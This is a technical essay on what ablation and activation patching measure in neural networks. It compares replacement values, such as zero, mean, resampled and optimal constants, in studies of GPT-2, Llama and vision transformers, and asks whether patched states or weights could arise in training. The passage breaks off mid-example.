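# What ablating a network component measures, and whether training could reach the ablated state

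## Ablation, patching and two meanings of an unreachable state

In an ablation experiment, a researcher switches off one part of a trained neural network, runs the network on ordinary inputs and measures how its behaviour changes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) compares ablation with lesion studies in neuroscience, where a deficit after damage to a brain region counts as evidence that the region helped to produce the impaired behaviour.

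To ablate part of a network, a researcher overwrites its output with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero or the part's average output. The part isn't deleted, because later layers still require numbers from it. In activation patching, the researcher overwrites the part's output on one input with the output it gave on another. Much of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms people can follow, relies on these two operations.

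Ablation and patching both put the network into a state that may never arise on its own. If performance then drops, the component may have been doing something useful, or the later layers may have failed because they received inputs unlike any in training. Neither explanation shows how the network would have turned out if it had been trained without the component.

### The parts of a transformer

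Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Every layer then adds its output to the residual stream, a running vector at each token position (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

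Attention heads move information between positions. At position i, a head computes a weight a_ij for each position j up to and including i, then adds Σ_j a_ij x_j W_OV to the stream at i, where x_j is the stream at position j. The query and key matrices determine the weights, and W_OV, the product of the value and output matrices, determines what the head copies. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on one position at a time. A block multiplies the stream by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number. Each output is the activation of one neuron, and it scales a fixed vector that the block adds to the stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

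Since everything enters the stream by addition, the logits are, setting aside a normalisation step, a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the original token. A researcher can therefore calculate a head's direct contribution to any logit without changing the network. The head's indirect contribution, through later components that use its output, is harder to see, so researchers use interventions to study it.

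Heads and neurons are convenient units, but the network need not store information one concept to a neuron. Most neurons respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. A popular hypothesis holds that features, meaning interpretable properties of the input, correspond to directions in activation space, possibly more of them than the space has dimensions. Researchers look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites an activation z as a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero:

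h(z) = ReLU((z − b_dec) W_enc + b_enc), and SAE(z) = h(z) W_dec + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖z − SAE(z)‖² plus a penalty α‖h(z)‖₁ that keeps h(z) sparse. Each row of W_dec is then a candidate feature, which researchers can ablate much as they would a head. The reconstruction is never perfect, so running the network on SAE(z) instead of z is itself a small intervention. "Component" will cover neurons, heads, layers, directions, learned features and circuits (subgraphs of the network responsible for a particular behaviour).

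### Interventions on a causal graph

One run of the network from input to logits, a forward pass, is a deterministic computation, and Ferrando and colleagues treat it as a causal graph. The nodes are the computations of the components and the edges carry activations from one to the next. Once the input x is fixed, every node has exactly one value. An intervention overrides the value a of one node with a chosen value ã, written do(a = ã) in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Everything upstream stays as it was, and everything downstream recomputes with the same weights as before. The effect of the intervention is the change in some metric m of the output f:

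effect = m(f(x)) − m(f(x | do(a = ã)))

Zero ablation, mean ablation and patching differ only in the replacement value ã. The experimenter can set any activation to any exact value and undo the change afterwards, a degree of control that no neuroscientist has over a brain. But the formula returns an effect for every ã, sensible or not, so the result may not mean anything useful.

### A worked case: indirect objects in GPT-2 small

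The best-known task studied with these methods comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which used GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model has to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", but the subject, "John", is a plausible wrong answer.

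Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Because softmax exponentiates logits, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Anything that raises both logits equally, such as the general expectation that a name comes next, cancels out, so the metric isolates the choice between the two names.

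A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and writing down the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads, in seven classes, that does roughly this. (Heads go by layer and number, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.)

- Duplicate Token heads, at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, fed by Previous Token heads, arrive at a similar signal by another route.
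- S-Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S is for "subject") carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next group away from "John".
- Name Mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.

Two further classes are Negative Name Movers, which lower the right answer's score, and Backup Name Movers, which take over the copying when the regular Name Movers are ablated. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

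To find these heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes. They replaced the output with what the same head produced when three unrelated names filled the sentence, and looked for large drops in the logit difference. Patching the S-Inhibition heads' input to the Name Movers made the Name Movers attend more to "John". To check the circuit as a whole, they ablated every head outside it, using averages over sentences with the same grammar and three different names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance. This is good evidence that the 26 heads can perform most of the task, but it comes from a very strange network in which 118 of the 144 heads output only averages.

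### Patching directions: distributed alignment search

If concepts lie along directions, patching whole heads or neurons will often move too much or too little. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns which directions to patch. The researcher first writes down a hypothesis in the form of a simple algorithm with named variables, say "is the first pair of objects equal?". DAS then takes the activation h_base from one input and h_source from another, rotates both, swaps the coordinates assigned to the variable, and rotates back:

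ĥ = R⁻¹((I − D) R h_base + D R h_source)

R is the rotation, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that selects the coordinates to swap. Gradient descent adjusts R, with the network's own weights frozen, until the swaps change the output as the algorithm predicts. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps for which the prediction is correct. On a network that judges whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, DAS scored 100%, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons scored 60%. However, DAS optimises for the same result that is then used as evidence. Geiger and colleagues also tried DAS on untrained random networks. It found nothing in small ones, but the accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

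### Two questions that one ablation seems to settle

Suppose that ablating head 9.9 lowers the logit difference. One might conclude that the head helps GPT-2 small produce the right name. One might also conclude that GPT-2 small would have been worse at the task without the head, but that is a claim about a network that nobody trained, the one that the same data and optimiser would have produced if the head had been missing from the start. The first conclusion is only about the existing network.

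The wording in the literature makes the two meanings easy to confuse. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) ablate a component by changing only its value and holding the rest of the model fixed. They call the resulting rise in loss, measured against the full model's own predictions, the ablation loss gap. Yet they define the component's importance by the best performance the model "could have achieved" without it, which sounds like a claim about a model trained without the component.

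Ablation can overstate or understate how much a network needed a component during training. The head's layer has eleven other heads, and training might well have routed the names through one of those without hurting performance. In that case, the ablation shows a large effect for a head the model could have done without. Conversely, a component could matter early in training, by helping something else develop, and do nothing by the end. Ablating it in the finished network would then show no effect. To find out what a network would have been without a component, researchers have to block the component while the network learns.

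Even a component's role is hard to infer from the loss gap. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage. Deletion removes information that the later layers needed, and spoofing inserts wrong information. If a Name Mover's output on the Mary sentence is replaced with its output on a sentence about Anna, the later layers lose "Mary" and gain "Anna", and the measured effect mixes the two. In the worse kind of spoofing, the inserted information contradicts what the other components still carry, and the network processes the sentence in a way it never processed any training input. Only the effect of deletion shows what the component was contributing. Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that an ablation can establish whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

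### Two meanings of "unreachable"

A natural objection is that the ablated network is in a state it could never reach. The objection has two versions, which need different evidence.

In one sense, a state is unreachable if it is an activation that no real input produces in the unmodified trained network. An activation that some real input does produce is called a visited state. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zero and noise ablation can push a model away from its natural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions patching experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

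Patching in values from real inputs can still create a state that no input produces, as a tiny network from the original DAS paper shows. The network computes "p and q" with two hidden neurons, whose joint state is the input (p, q) rotated by 20°, and it outputs True when the two neurons sum to more than 1.8. The four possible inputs produce the hidden states (0, 0), (−0.34, 0.94), (0.94, 0.34) and (0.60, 1.28). If we run the input "False, True" and patch in the first neuron's value from "True, True", the state becomes (0.60, 0.94), a pair that no input produces. The sum is 1.54, so the network outputs False, although changing p to True should have made the answer True. Patching along the rotated direction instead gives (0.60, 1.28), which the input "True, True" does produce, and the right answer. So patching into an unvisited state can hide a mechanism that the network really has. This does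 not always do harm, and Grant and colleagues argue that the harm depends on the claim being made and on how the later layers respond. But under the formal theory in *Causal Abstraction*, when researchers match a network's internal values to the variables of an algorithm, values that no input produces get no interpretation.

The other version of the objection is about weights. Zero-ablating a head on every input is the same as setting its output matrix to zero, so one can ask whether training would ever arrive at those weights. Sometimes it provably would not. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) studies quantities that stay constant under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, whatever the training data. Gradient flow cannot reach weights at which such a quantity differs from its starting value. Ordinary stochastic gradient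 descent preserves these quantities only approximately, and they mostly disappear under a simplified form of Adam, a widely used optimiser. Whether weights are training-reachable therefore depends on the starting point and the optimiser, whereas the inputs determine whether an activation is a visited state.

A network with two weights is enough to distinguish the two meanings of "unreachable". Let the hidden unit be a = u·x and the output be v·a. Suppose the network is trained to output x and ends with u = v = 1. The ablation sets a to zero.

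In the first case, v is fixed at 1 and only u is trained, starting from −1, with the inputs 1 and 2. In the trained network a is 1 or 2, never zero, so ablation creates a state that the trained network never visits. But the ablated network is the same as the network with u = 0, which training passed through on the way from −1 to 1.

If we now train both weights, starting from u = v = ½, and add 0 to the inputs, zero becomes a visited state because the input 0 produces it. One way to reproduce the ablation in the weights is to set v to zero and leave u at 1. Under gradient flow, though, u changes at the rate −v·g and v at the rate −u·g, where g is the same number in both, so u² − v² stays at its initial value of 0. At the ablated weights it is 1, and if we instead set u to zero and keep v at 1, it is −1. No choice of training labels will therefore lead from this start to either point.

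The only weights that satisfy the law and remove the unit's contribution are u = v = 0, so training could have removed that contribution only by also changing the weight that the ablation left alone. The ablation is still a valid test of what the unit does in the trained network, where the output depends entirely on the unit.

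## Comparisons of replacement values in the same network

To ablate a component, researchers must choose a value ã to replace its output. They have used at least six kinds of value, which can give very different results for the same component. Below, A(x) is the component's output on input x, f(x) is the network's normal prediction, and f_a(x) is its prediction with the component's output held at a. X and X′ are two independent random draws from the inputs under study, E is an average over such draws, and L is a loss.

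| Ablation | Replacement value ã | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component adds nothing at all? |
| Mean | E[A(X′)] | What happens if it gives its average output whatever the input? |
| Noise | a random draw with the same mean and variance as A | Is an output of the usual size and spread enough? |
| Resample | A(X′) | What happens if the output belongs to some other input? |
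| Counterfactual-input | A(π(x)), where π(x) is x with a relevant detail changed | How much depends on that detail? |
| Optimal | a* = argmin_a E[L(f_a(X), f(X))] | How well can the rest of the network do with the best fixed value? |

An older form of noise ablation adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of a few important tokens and lets it spread through the network, so some information about the input x remains. Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value ã is statistically independent of the input, and partial otherwise. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total. Counterfactual-input ablation, or activation patching with a matched second input, is partial because the two inputs usually share most of their words.

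*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into an average μ and a variation δ(x). Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). If a head outputs the same vector on every input, zeroing it may severely damage the network's performance, but mean and resample ablation will have no effect.

### The case against zero and the mean

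Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network by resampling the activations that the explanation treats as unimportant and checking whether the behaviour persists. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives three arguments for resampling instead of zero or mean ablation.

The first uses a picture of a module with a two-dimensional output. The real outputs form a scatter of points, and zero and the mean both lie away from them. Suppose, for example, that the outputs lie on a circle of radius 1 around the point (3, 0), and a later layer computes the squared distance from that point. The result is 1 on every real input. Mean ablation moves the output to the centre, which changes the result to 0, and zero ablation changes it to 9. Training gave the network no reason to behave sensibly with either value. A resampled output stays on the circle, so the result is still 1.

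The second argument is that the resulting error can go either way. Suppose a model that predicts a quantity gives larger answers when one module is set to its mean, and the module is irrelevant to the inputs under study. Mean ablation will worsen performance and make the module look useful if the model's predictions on those inputs are usually too high, but will improve performance and make the module look harmful if they are usually too low.

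The third concerns a network with modules M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step. The network normally computes its answer from M1 and M2, and uses M3 only when dropout has switched M2 off. If a researcher zeroes M2, M3 takes over, performance hardly changes, and M2 appears unused. If the researcher instead replaces M2's output with its output on another input, the network uses that output and performance falls. Zero ablation therefore gives the wrong idea of what M2 normally does, even though the zeroed state occurred throughout training. So an ablation doesn't necessarily reveal a component's normal role just because the network encountered the ablated state in training.

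Resampling can also create a combination of activations that no input would produce, as patching did in the two-neuron "p and q" network. Li and Janson point out that the neurons in a layer nearly determine one another's values, so almost any change to a single neuron creates such a combination.

### Optimal ablation

Resampling also adds wrong information. Li and Janson give the example of a classifier with two possible inputs that depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label 50%, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter inserts the component's output from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Even in a milder setting, where the prediction is linear in the component's output and the loss is squared error, resampling raises the loss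 by exactly twice as much as mean ablation, although neither replacement value carries any information about the input. Li and Janson call this extra damage spoofing.

Their alternative is meant to answer the question by which they define importance: what is the best performance the model could have achieved without the component? In symbols, the ablation loss gap is

Δ = E[L(f_ã(X), f(X))] − E[L(f(X), f(X))]

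The second term is zero with their usual loss, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two predicted distributions. "Best" means that the experimenter should take the value with the lowest loss, a*, among those that carry no information about the input.

No total ablation can have a smaller gap than optimal ablation. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component's output is replaced with the constant a. If the replacement ã is random but independent of the input, its loss is an average of g over the values ã takes, which can't be lower than the minimum, g(a*). Li and Janson conclude that any excess over the optimal gap must be spoofing, because a* does less damage while conveying no more information about the input. They don't claim that the optimal gap is free of spoofing. If a component normally carries strong and exact information, every possible replacement value may convey something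 false.

There is no general formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean on the task and adjust the constant by stochastic gradient descent, with the network's weights frozen. The mean is itself the best constant if the loss is squared error and the prediction is linear in the component's output, with coefficients independent of that output. Optimal ablation extends the idea to nonlinear networks.

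However, a* need not be close to any value the component produces on the data. In the two-input classifier, the component produces only two values, and each makes the network give one label a probability of 100%. If some constant makes the network give both labels 50%, no input produces that constant. Replacing the component's output with a value it never produces can therefore distort the network's predictions less than using one it does produce.

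Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, ablating each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks in turn.

| Ablation | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual-input ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
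| Counterfactual-input | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing does nine times as much damage as the optimal constant. If the argument about spoofing is right, most of what zero ablation measures in this network is unrelated to the information that the component carried. Counterfactual-input ablation and optimal ablation nearly agree on the median component, but their average gaps differ by a factor of eight, so at most half of the components account for most of the difference. Li and Janson infer in their conference slides that much of the loss from counterfactual-input ablation must also come from spoofing, because this method removes less information than optimal ablation but causes more loss.

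Li and Janson also searched for circuits, ablating every connection outside the circuit. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections left intact, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under counterfactual-input ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. This is harder to interpret than the results for single components, because the search trained the constants while choosing the connections. They concede that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the network did not use before, but think a network is unlikely to have many of these for a complex task, since redundancy wastes capacity. But GPT-2 small has Backup Name Movers for this task, so I would not rely much on that argument.

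Another test used causal tracing, in which researchers corrupt the subject of a factual prompt and then restore some components to see which of them bring back the right answer. Li and Janson corrupted the subject with an optimal constant instead of noise. In GPT-2 XL, restoring a window of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token then recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% under noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The optimal constant thus narrows down where the network seems to retrieve the fact, but nobody knows the true locations in GPT-2 XL, so we can't tell whether the narrower result is also more accurate.

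### What a constant with frozen weights can tell us

Optimal ablation adjusts one constant and keeps every other weight at its trained value, so it can't describe a model that never had the component, despite the words "could have achieved".

A small network illustrates the difference between the two questions. It has two hidden units and the output u₁v₁x + u₂v₂x, and it is trained to output x, where x is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both weights start at 0.5 in the first unit and at 0.01 in the second. Under gradient flow, the weights of both units grow in proportion, so their ratio stays at 50 to 1. At the end of training, the first unit supplies 99.96% of the output and the second 0.04%.

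For the first unit, the best constant replacement is 0, which is also the unit's mean, so zero, mean and optimal ablation are identical. Ablating the unit almost eliminates the output and raises the squared error from 0 to nearly 1, as high as that of a network that always outputs 0. But if the first unit had been missing from the start of training, the second would have grown until it produced the whole output, and the error would have been 0. Although the three methods agree, they all overestimate the error of a network trained without the unit.

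The optimal gap is an upper bound on how much the loss has to rise without the component's information, because the frozen weights together with a* are one way of doing without it, and the best possible way is at least as good. A particular training run could end up better or worse than the frozen weights with a*. Li and Janson consider training the network with dropout, so that later layers learn to treat zero as a sign that a component is off. They object that this changes the network under study and encourages it to spread each computation over many redundant parts. The objection is fair for their purpose of explaining an existing network.

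### Experiments in which the choice changes the conclusion

Zhang and Nanda (2023) made an early systematic comparison in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They corrupted a prompt, either by adding heavy Gaussian noise to the key words or by swapping those words for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They then restored components to their original values and measured how much this recovered the right answer. When they restored MLP layers in GPT-2 XL after adding noise, recovery peaked clearly around layer 16. The peak was two to five times as high as with word swaps, where it barely stood out.

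On the indirect-object task, different heads appeared important under noise than under a word swap. Noise even made head 0.10, a Duplicate Token head that helps with the task, look harmful. Zhang and Nanda found a likely reason in the Name Mover heads, which give 58% of their attention to the right name on normal sentences. Under noise, they give 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads after a word swap brought back the whole logit difference (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery), but restoring them under noise brought back only 0.49. The noise also seems to have damaged the route from these heads to the output.

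Zhang and Nanda recommend word swaps, which keep the corrupted prompt within the range of normal text. They don't dismiss the results from noise as illusions. On some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, word swaps gave sharper peaks than noise. The results also depend on which word is swapped. When they corrupted the second mention of the subject, most of the Name Movers went undetected, but nearly every method found all three when they corrupted the first mention and the indirect object.

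Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, turned to whole circuits. They list six choices that anyone testing a circuit has to make:

- how finely to divide the network, for instance into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them or whole paths from input to output
- which replacement value to use
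- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to ablate the circuit itself or everything outside it

Seven earlier papers had used seven different combinations. Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit, which had originally kept 87% of the model's logit difference. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the logit difference in favor of the right name was larger in the circuit than in the full model. Resampled values gave lower scores than means, and ablating at every position lowered the scores further. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, where the wrong name had the higher logit. Scores also varied widely between sentences, reaching tens of thousands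 of percent for a few. The test that gave scores above 100% best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, so the 87% is weaker evidence for the circuit than it appears.

These experiments used models that are now several years old. More recent work has found the same sensitivity elsewhere, and one of the clearest cases comes from vision. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Some models add register tokens, which correspond to no part of the image and give the network somewhere to store global information. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, replaced the registers after every layer in several ways. In the small version of DINOv3, accuracy at classifying images was as follows:

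| Registers | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62.0% |
| Zero | 25.4% |
| Mean | 62.1% |
| Matched noise | 62.0% |
| Registers from other images | 62.0% |

The other rows show that these networks work with almost any plausible register. Zeroing shows that they fail with empty registers, but it doesn't show that the registers hold something essential about each image. Replacing a token with its mean can detect image-specific content where it exists. When Parodi and colleagues did this to the token that summarises the whole image, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance. They also checked that the register replacements changed something inside the network. In DINOv3 the change was tiny, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 or more between the patch features before and after. An older model, DINOv2 with registers, is the better test because the similarity was about 0.95, and accuracy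 still stayed within a percentage point. All the tests used fixed features from the trained network, so the registers' contents might still matter after further training.

The choice of replacement value can reverse the direction of an effect. In a 2026 experiment on one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, zeroing one attention head lowered a sparse-autoencoder feature for repeated words by 57%, while mean ablation of the same head raised it by 7%. Under mean ablation, no head in the layer changed the feature by more than about 14%. Zero ablation alone would have suggested a simple circuit in which one head drives the feature. The percentages come from a single run, but a difference of scale would not easily explain the opposite signs.

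Circuits are especially sensitive to the choice of replacement value, because testing one means ablating most of the network. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits for completing the documentation of a Python function. These circuits were found by replacing the connections outside them with values from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, circuits in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.00, but one in Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.92. Circuits that kept working when the ablation method changed generally included most of the network.

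In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits did slightly better on the group of inputs they came from than on other groups, which suggests specialisation. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling and in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. The paper attributes the advantage to the resampled activations. That may be right, but in the larger models zero-ablating connections left accuracy at 0.5% or lower, which is too low for a circuit to show specialisation.

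Some conclusions depend less on the replacement value. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that serve one kind of task more than others. Ablating the language-task neurons lowered accuracy on language tasks by 19.6 points with counterfactual inputs, 8.5 with zeros and 6.2 with means. Accuracy on other tasks never dropped by more than 0.7 points. The size of the effect varies threefold, but the claim that these neurons mainly serve language holds under all three replacements.

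Agreement between zero and mean ablation is less informative when mean activations are close to zero, because the two methods then insert almost the same value. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the effects of the two methods across several language models. In five model families, including Llama and Mistral, the correlation was at least 0.988, but the mean activations were around 0.0001 or smaller. In GPT-2, where the means are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Most early comparisons used GPT-2, so the gaps measured in them between zero and mean ablation may not carry over to newer models.

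### Letting an adversary choose what to ablate

When researchers ablate thousands of components together, errors can cancel. Suppose ablating one component outside a circuit changes the logit difference by +5, and ablating another changes it by −5. Ablating both leaves it unchanged, so the circuit seems complete without them. An algorithm that searches for small circuits with good scores will tend to find sets of ablations that cancel in this way. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* raises a related concern that pruning transformers whose weights are mostly zero yields small, readable circuits that may not match the model's real computation.

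One proposal is to stop ablating everything outside the circuit. The researcher chooses the set C of components to keep, and an adversary chooses which of the others to ablate, so as to make the loss as high as possible:

loss(C) = max over S outside C of E[L(f with S ablated, f)]

In the example, the adversary would ablate one of the two components and leave the other running, which exposes the cancellation. In practice, the adversary is an optimisation procedure that adjusts a mask by gradient ascent. It has to use the same mask for a whole batch of inputs, because masks fitted separately to the random noise in each input could make even a correct circuit fail.

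A circuit that passes this test has much stronger support than one that passes ordinary ablation, because the parts outside it seem to be irrelevant in any combination. Failure is harder to interpret, because the adversary searches for the most damaging mixture of live and ablated parts. It may well find a state that no input produces, and the network may respond badly only for that reason. Each ablated part still needs a replacement value, so using an adversary adds a seventh choice to the six that Miller and colleagues list.

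### Whether one ablation is best

Li and Janson regard optimal ablation as the canonical way to measure a component's importance. Miller and colleagues deny that any method could be canonical. They write, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." They would use zero ablation to find everything that makes GPT-2 small produce the right name, including the parts that make it predict a name at all, whereas they would use means over similar sentences to find only the parts that determine which name it predicts, since those means preserve the information that a name comes next.

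Miller and colleagues' best evidence comes from a tiny transformer whose weights they know exactly, because a program called Tracr compiled them from a written algorithm. At each position, the network outputs the share of characters so far that are an x. One connection gives an attention head the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zeroing destroys it, which makes the connection seem essential. Earlier researchers had tested three search algorithms that relied on resampling, but treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and all three fell short. When Miller and colleagues made all three ablate connections and compared the results with the resampling circuit instead, each algorithm recovered it perfectly.

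With optimal ablation, the experimenter still has to decide whether knowing the position is part of the task, because optimising the constants can't determine this. Li and Janson fit a separate constant for each token position when testing single heads (later positions share one), but use one constant for all positions when testing circuits. In the Tracr network, separate constants could reproduce the position information and make the connection look unnecessary, while a single constant would lose that information.

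The two sides also differ on whether spoofing is an error. If the aim is to measure how much a network loses without some information, misleading the later layers spoils the measurement, and Li and Janson's proof identifies the constant that does the least harm. But if a researcher claims that a head carries the name "Mary", replacing its output with one that carries "Anna" and seeing the network answer "Anna" supports the claim far better than seeing it become less certain. That experiment needs a misleading value, so an optimal constant would be unsuitable. I think Miller and colleagues are right about ablation in general, and Li and Janson are right about the one question they pose, as long as it isn't mistaken for a question about retraining.

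Recent papers differ in the replacement values they use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation, but calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with means. *Thinking Sparks!* also uses zeros, partly because mean ablation hardly distinguished between groups of heads, and claims only that the heads are necessary under complete removal. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares circuits found with counterfactual-input, mean and optimal ablation, although optimal ablation takes too long to compute exactly on larger models. It scores every circuit by counterfactual-input ablation, so a circuit chosen for how well it works with optimal constants is scored on a different task from the one it was chosen for, much as the search algorithms were in the Tracr experiment.

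## Mathematical arguments about activations that no input produces

Activation patching can create a state that no input produces, even though every number it inserts comes from a real input. This happened in the two-neuron "p and q" network. Grant and colleagues prove that it can happen for almost any shape that the states produced by inputs might form, and then work out when it matters.

### Mixing coordinates from two visited states

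Suppose the visited states for one class of inputs fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take two of them, c + u and c + v, where neither u nor v is longer than r. A patch that keeps the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other gives

ĥ = (c₁ + u₁, c₂ + v₂)

The squared distance from the centre is u₁² + v₂², so the patched state lies outside the disc whenever this sum exceeds r². If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), both original states lie on the edge of the disc, and the patched state is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge. This is the largest distance possible, because u₁² and v₂² are each at most r².

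The proof shows that some pairs leave the disc, but not how many. If the visited states fill the disc evenly, about 9.5% of random pairs (½ − 4/π²) leave it. If the visited states lie only on the rim, almost every patch leaves the rim. So patching is much more likely to create an unvisited state when the visited states form a thin curve than when they fill a solid region.

In general, a set of activations is closed under patching if any mixture of coordinates from two members is also a member. Grant and colleagues prove that a set has this property only if it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. For any such combination (t₁, …, t_d), each value t_i appears in coordinate i of some member. Patching these values one at a time into any member produces another member at each step, and the last step produces the full combination, which must therefore be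 in the set.

If the set is also convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points), each coordinate ranges over an interval and the set is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes don't meet the condition. A few non-convex sets do, such as the four corners of a square with sides parallel to the axes.

This explains why patching along the rotated direction worked in the "p and q" network when patching a single neuron didn't. The four hidden states are the corners of a tilted square whose sides are parallel to the rotated directions. A rotation found by DAS can therefore avoid activations that no input produces, as long as every value of the patched variable occurs together with every value of everything else at that layer. Properties of real sentences are correlated, so this will rarely be exactly true of a language model.

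### How far three common methods move activations

The theorem gives no distances, so Grant and colleagues measured them for three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two conditions' average activations to a third activation. They used it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a task about which attribute belongs to which entity, with 100 contexts and four token positions.
- For sparse-autoencoder reconstruction, they took 2,000 reconstructed activations from layer 25 of the same model.
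- Boundless DAS is a version of DAS that also learns how many directions to swap. They took 1,000 patched activations from a 7-billion-parameter model derived from Llama, which was doing a price-tagging task.

They compared the natural and intervened activations by earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. As a baseline, they measured the distance between the natural activations and a second natural set, the activations that the interventions were supposed to imitate. With all three methods, the intervened activations were further from the natural ones than this baseline. For mean-difference patching, the distance is averaged over all layers, but the two sets also differ visibly in a plot of layer 10, where the distance was smallest.

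All the natural activations came from the task under study, so the measurements show only that the interventions produced activations unusual for that task. Some other text might produce them. Earth mover's distance also counts movement in every direction equally, including directions that don't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the three methods are invalid.

### When leaving the visited states is harmless

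If the next step in the network multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh. These vectors form the null-space of W. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any function ψ, such as all the remaining layers together. The behavioural null-space of ψ, over a set X of activations, contains every v for which

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X

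They call a departure of this kind harmless to claims about ψ as a whole, but it can still invalidate a claim about the steps inside ψ. If one row of W is (1, 1) and v is (1, −1), adding v raises the first product by 1 and lowers the second by 1, so their sum stays the same. An experimenter measuring how much the first coordinate contributes would get a wrong number, even though the output never changed.

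A departure can also be harmless because later layers use only part of what a variable encodes. Suppose a and b rise together, so that b is always 0.1 when a = 1 and 0.5 when a = 5. Suppose also that later layers use only the sign of b. Patching b = 0.1 into the state with a = 5 gives (5, 0.1), which no input produces. But b is still positive, so the output correctly stays the same.

### A patch that works through a silent unit

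Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is silent on natural inputs in a given context but influences the output under the intervention. Their example is a network with four inputs and three hidden units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

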